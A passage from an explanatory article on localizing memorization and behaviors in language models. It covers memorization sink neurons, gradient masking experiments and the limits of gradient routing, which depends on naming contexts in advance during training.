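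The method relies on interference between documents. Shared neurons learn both grammar and exact wording from a document, but training on other documents reinforces the grammar and tends to overwrite the wording. A sink neuron is active on fewer documents, so it retains the wording for longer. Ghosal and colleagues show mathematically that forgetting increases with the number of training steps on other examples and with how similar those examples are to the memorized one, which agrees with the dot-product rule.

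The researchers trained a small model on 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. An ordinary model recited the repeated stories almost perfectly. After the researchers deleted the sinks, the loss on those stories rose to about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorized them, and the model did about as well on new stories as the ordinary one. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method removed at least half of the advantage on memorized text. Smaller models lost more general ability. A document that gets a different identity when it reappears is the equivalent here of a missing label. The method still worked when this happened in 10 percent of repetitions, but it worked much less well at 50 percent.

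Ghosal and colleagues also tried a stricter form of gradient masking, in which repeated stories could change only the memorization neurons and other stories could change only the remaining neurons. The model learned general language more slowly, and deleting the memorization neurons still made it worse, because the remaining neurons had adapted to their output during training. So controlling which weights an example changes doesn't guarantee that a network will work as well without those weights.

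Ghosal and colleagues found that repeated stories were hard to remove from ordinary models without general damage, whereas random strings of tokens were easier. The difficulty with stories seems to conflict with the clean removal of memorized passages from OLMo-2. The results may differ because Ghosal and colleagues deleted whole neurons, while the OLMo-2 edit removed directions in the weights.

### Naming the context in advance

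A developer who wanted to protect an office assistant's behavior in emergencies could add a module for that behavior and train it on labeled emergencies. Through absorption, the module would probably also come to handle some unlabeled emergencies. This approach would add weights, reduce general performance somewhat and complicate training. The rest of the network would still have to process the message and generate the reply.

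Even if the developer froze the module, later training could change its inputs, much as fine-tuning changed the routing of harmful requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation they created.

All of these methods require some information about the context during training. Gradient routing needs labels for at least some examples. EMO and memorization sinks need only document boundaries or identities, but the context still has to appear in those documents. If nobody foresaw a context and the training data doesn't contain it, these methods can't assign it to a module.
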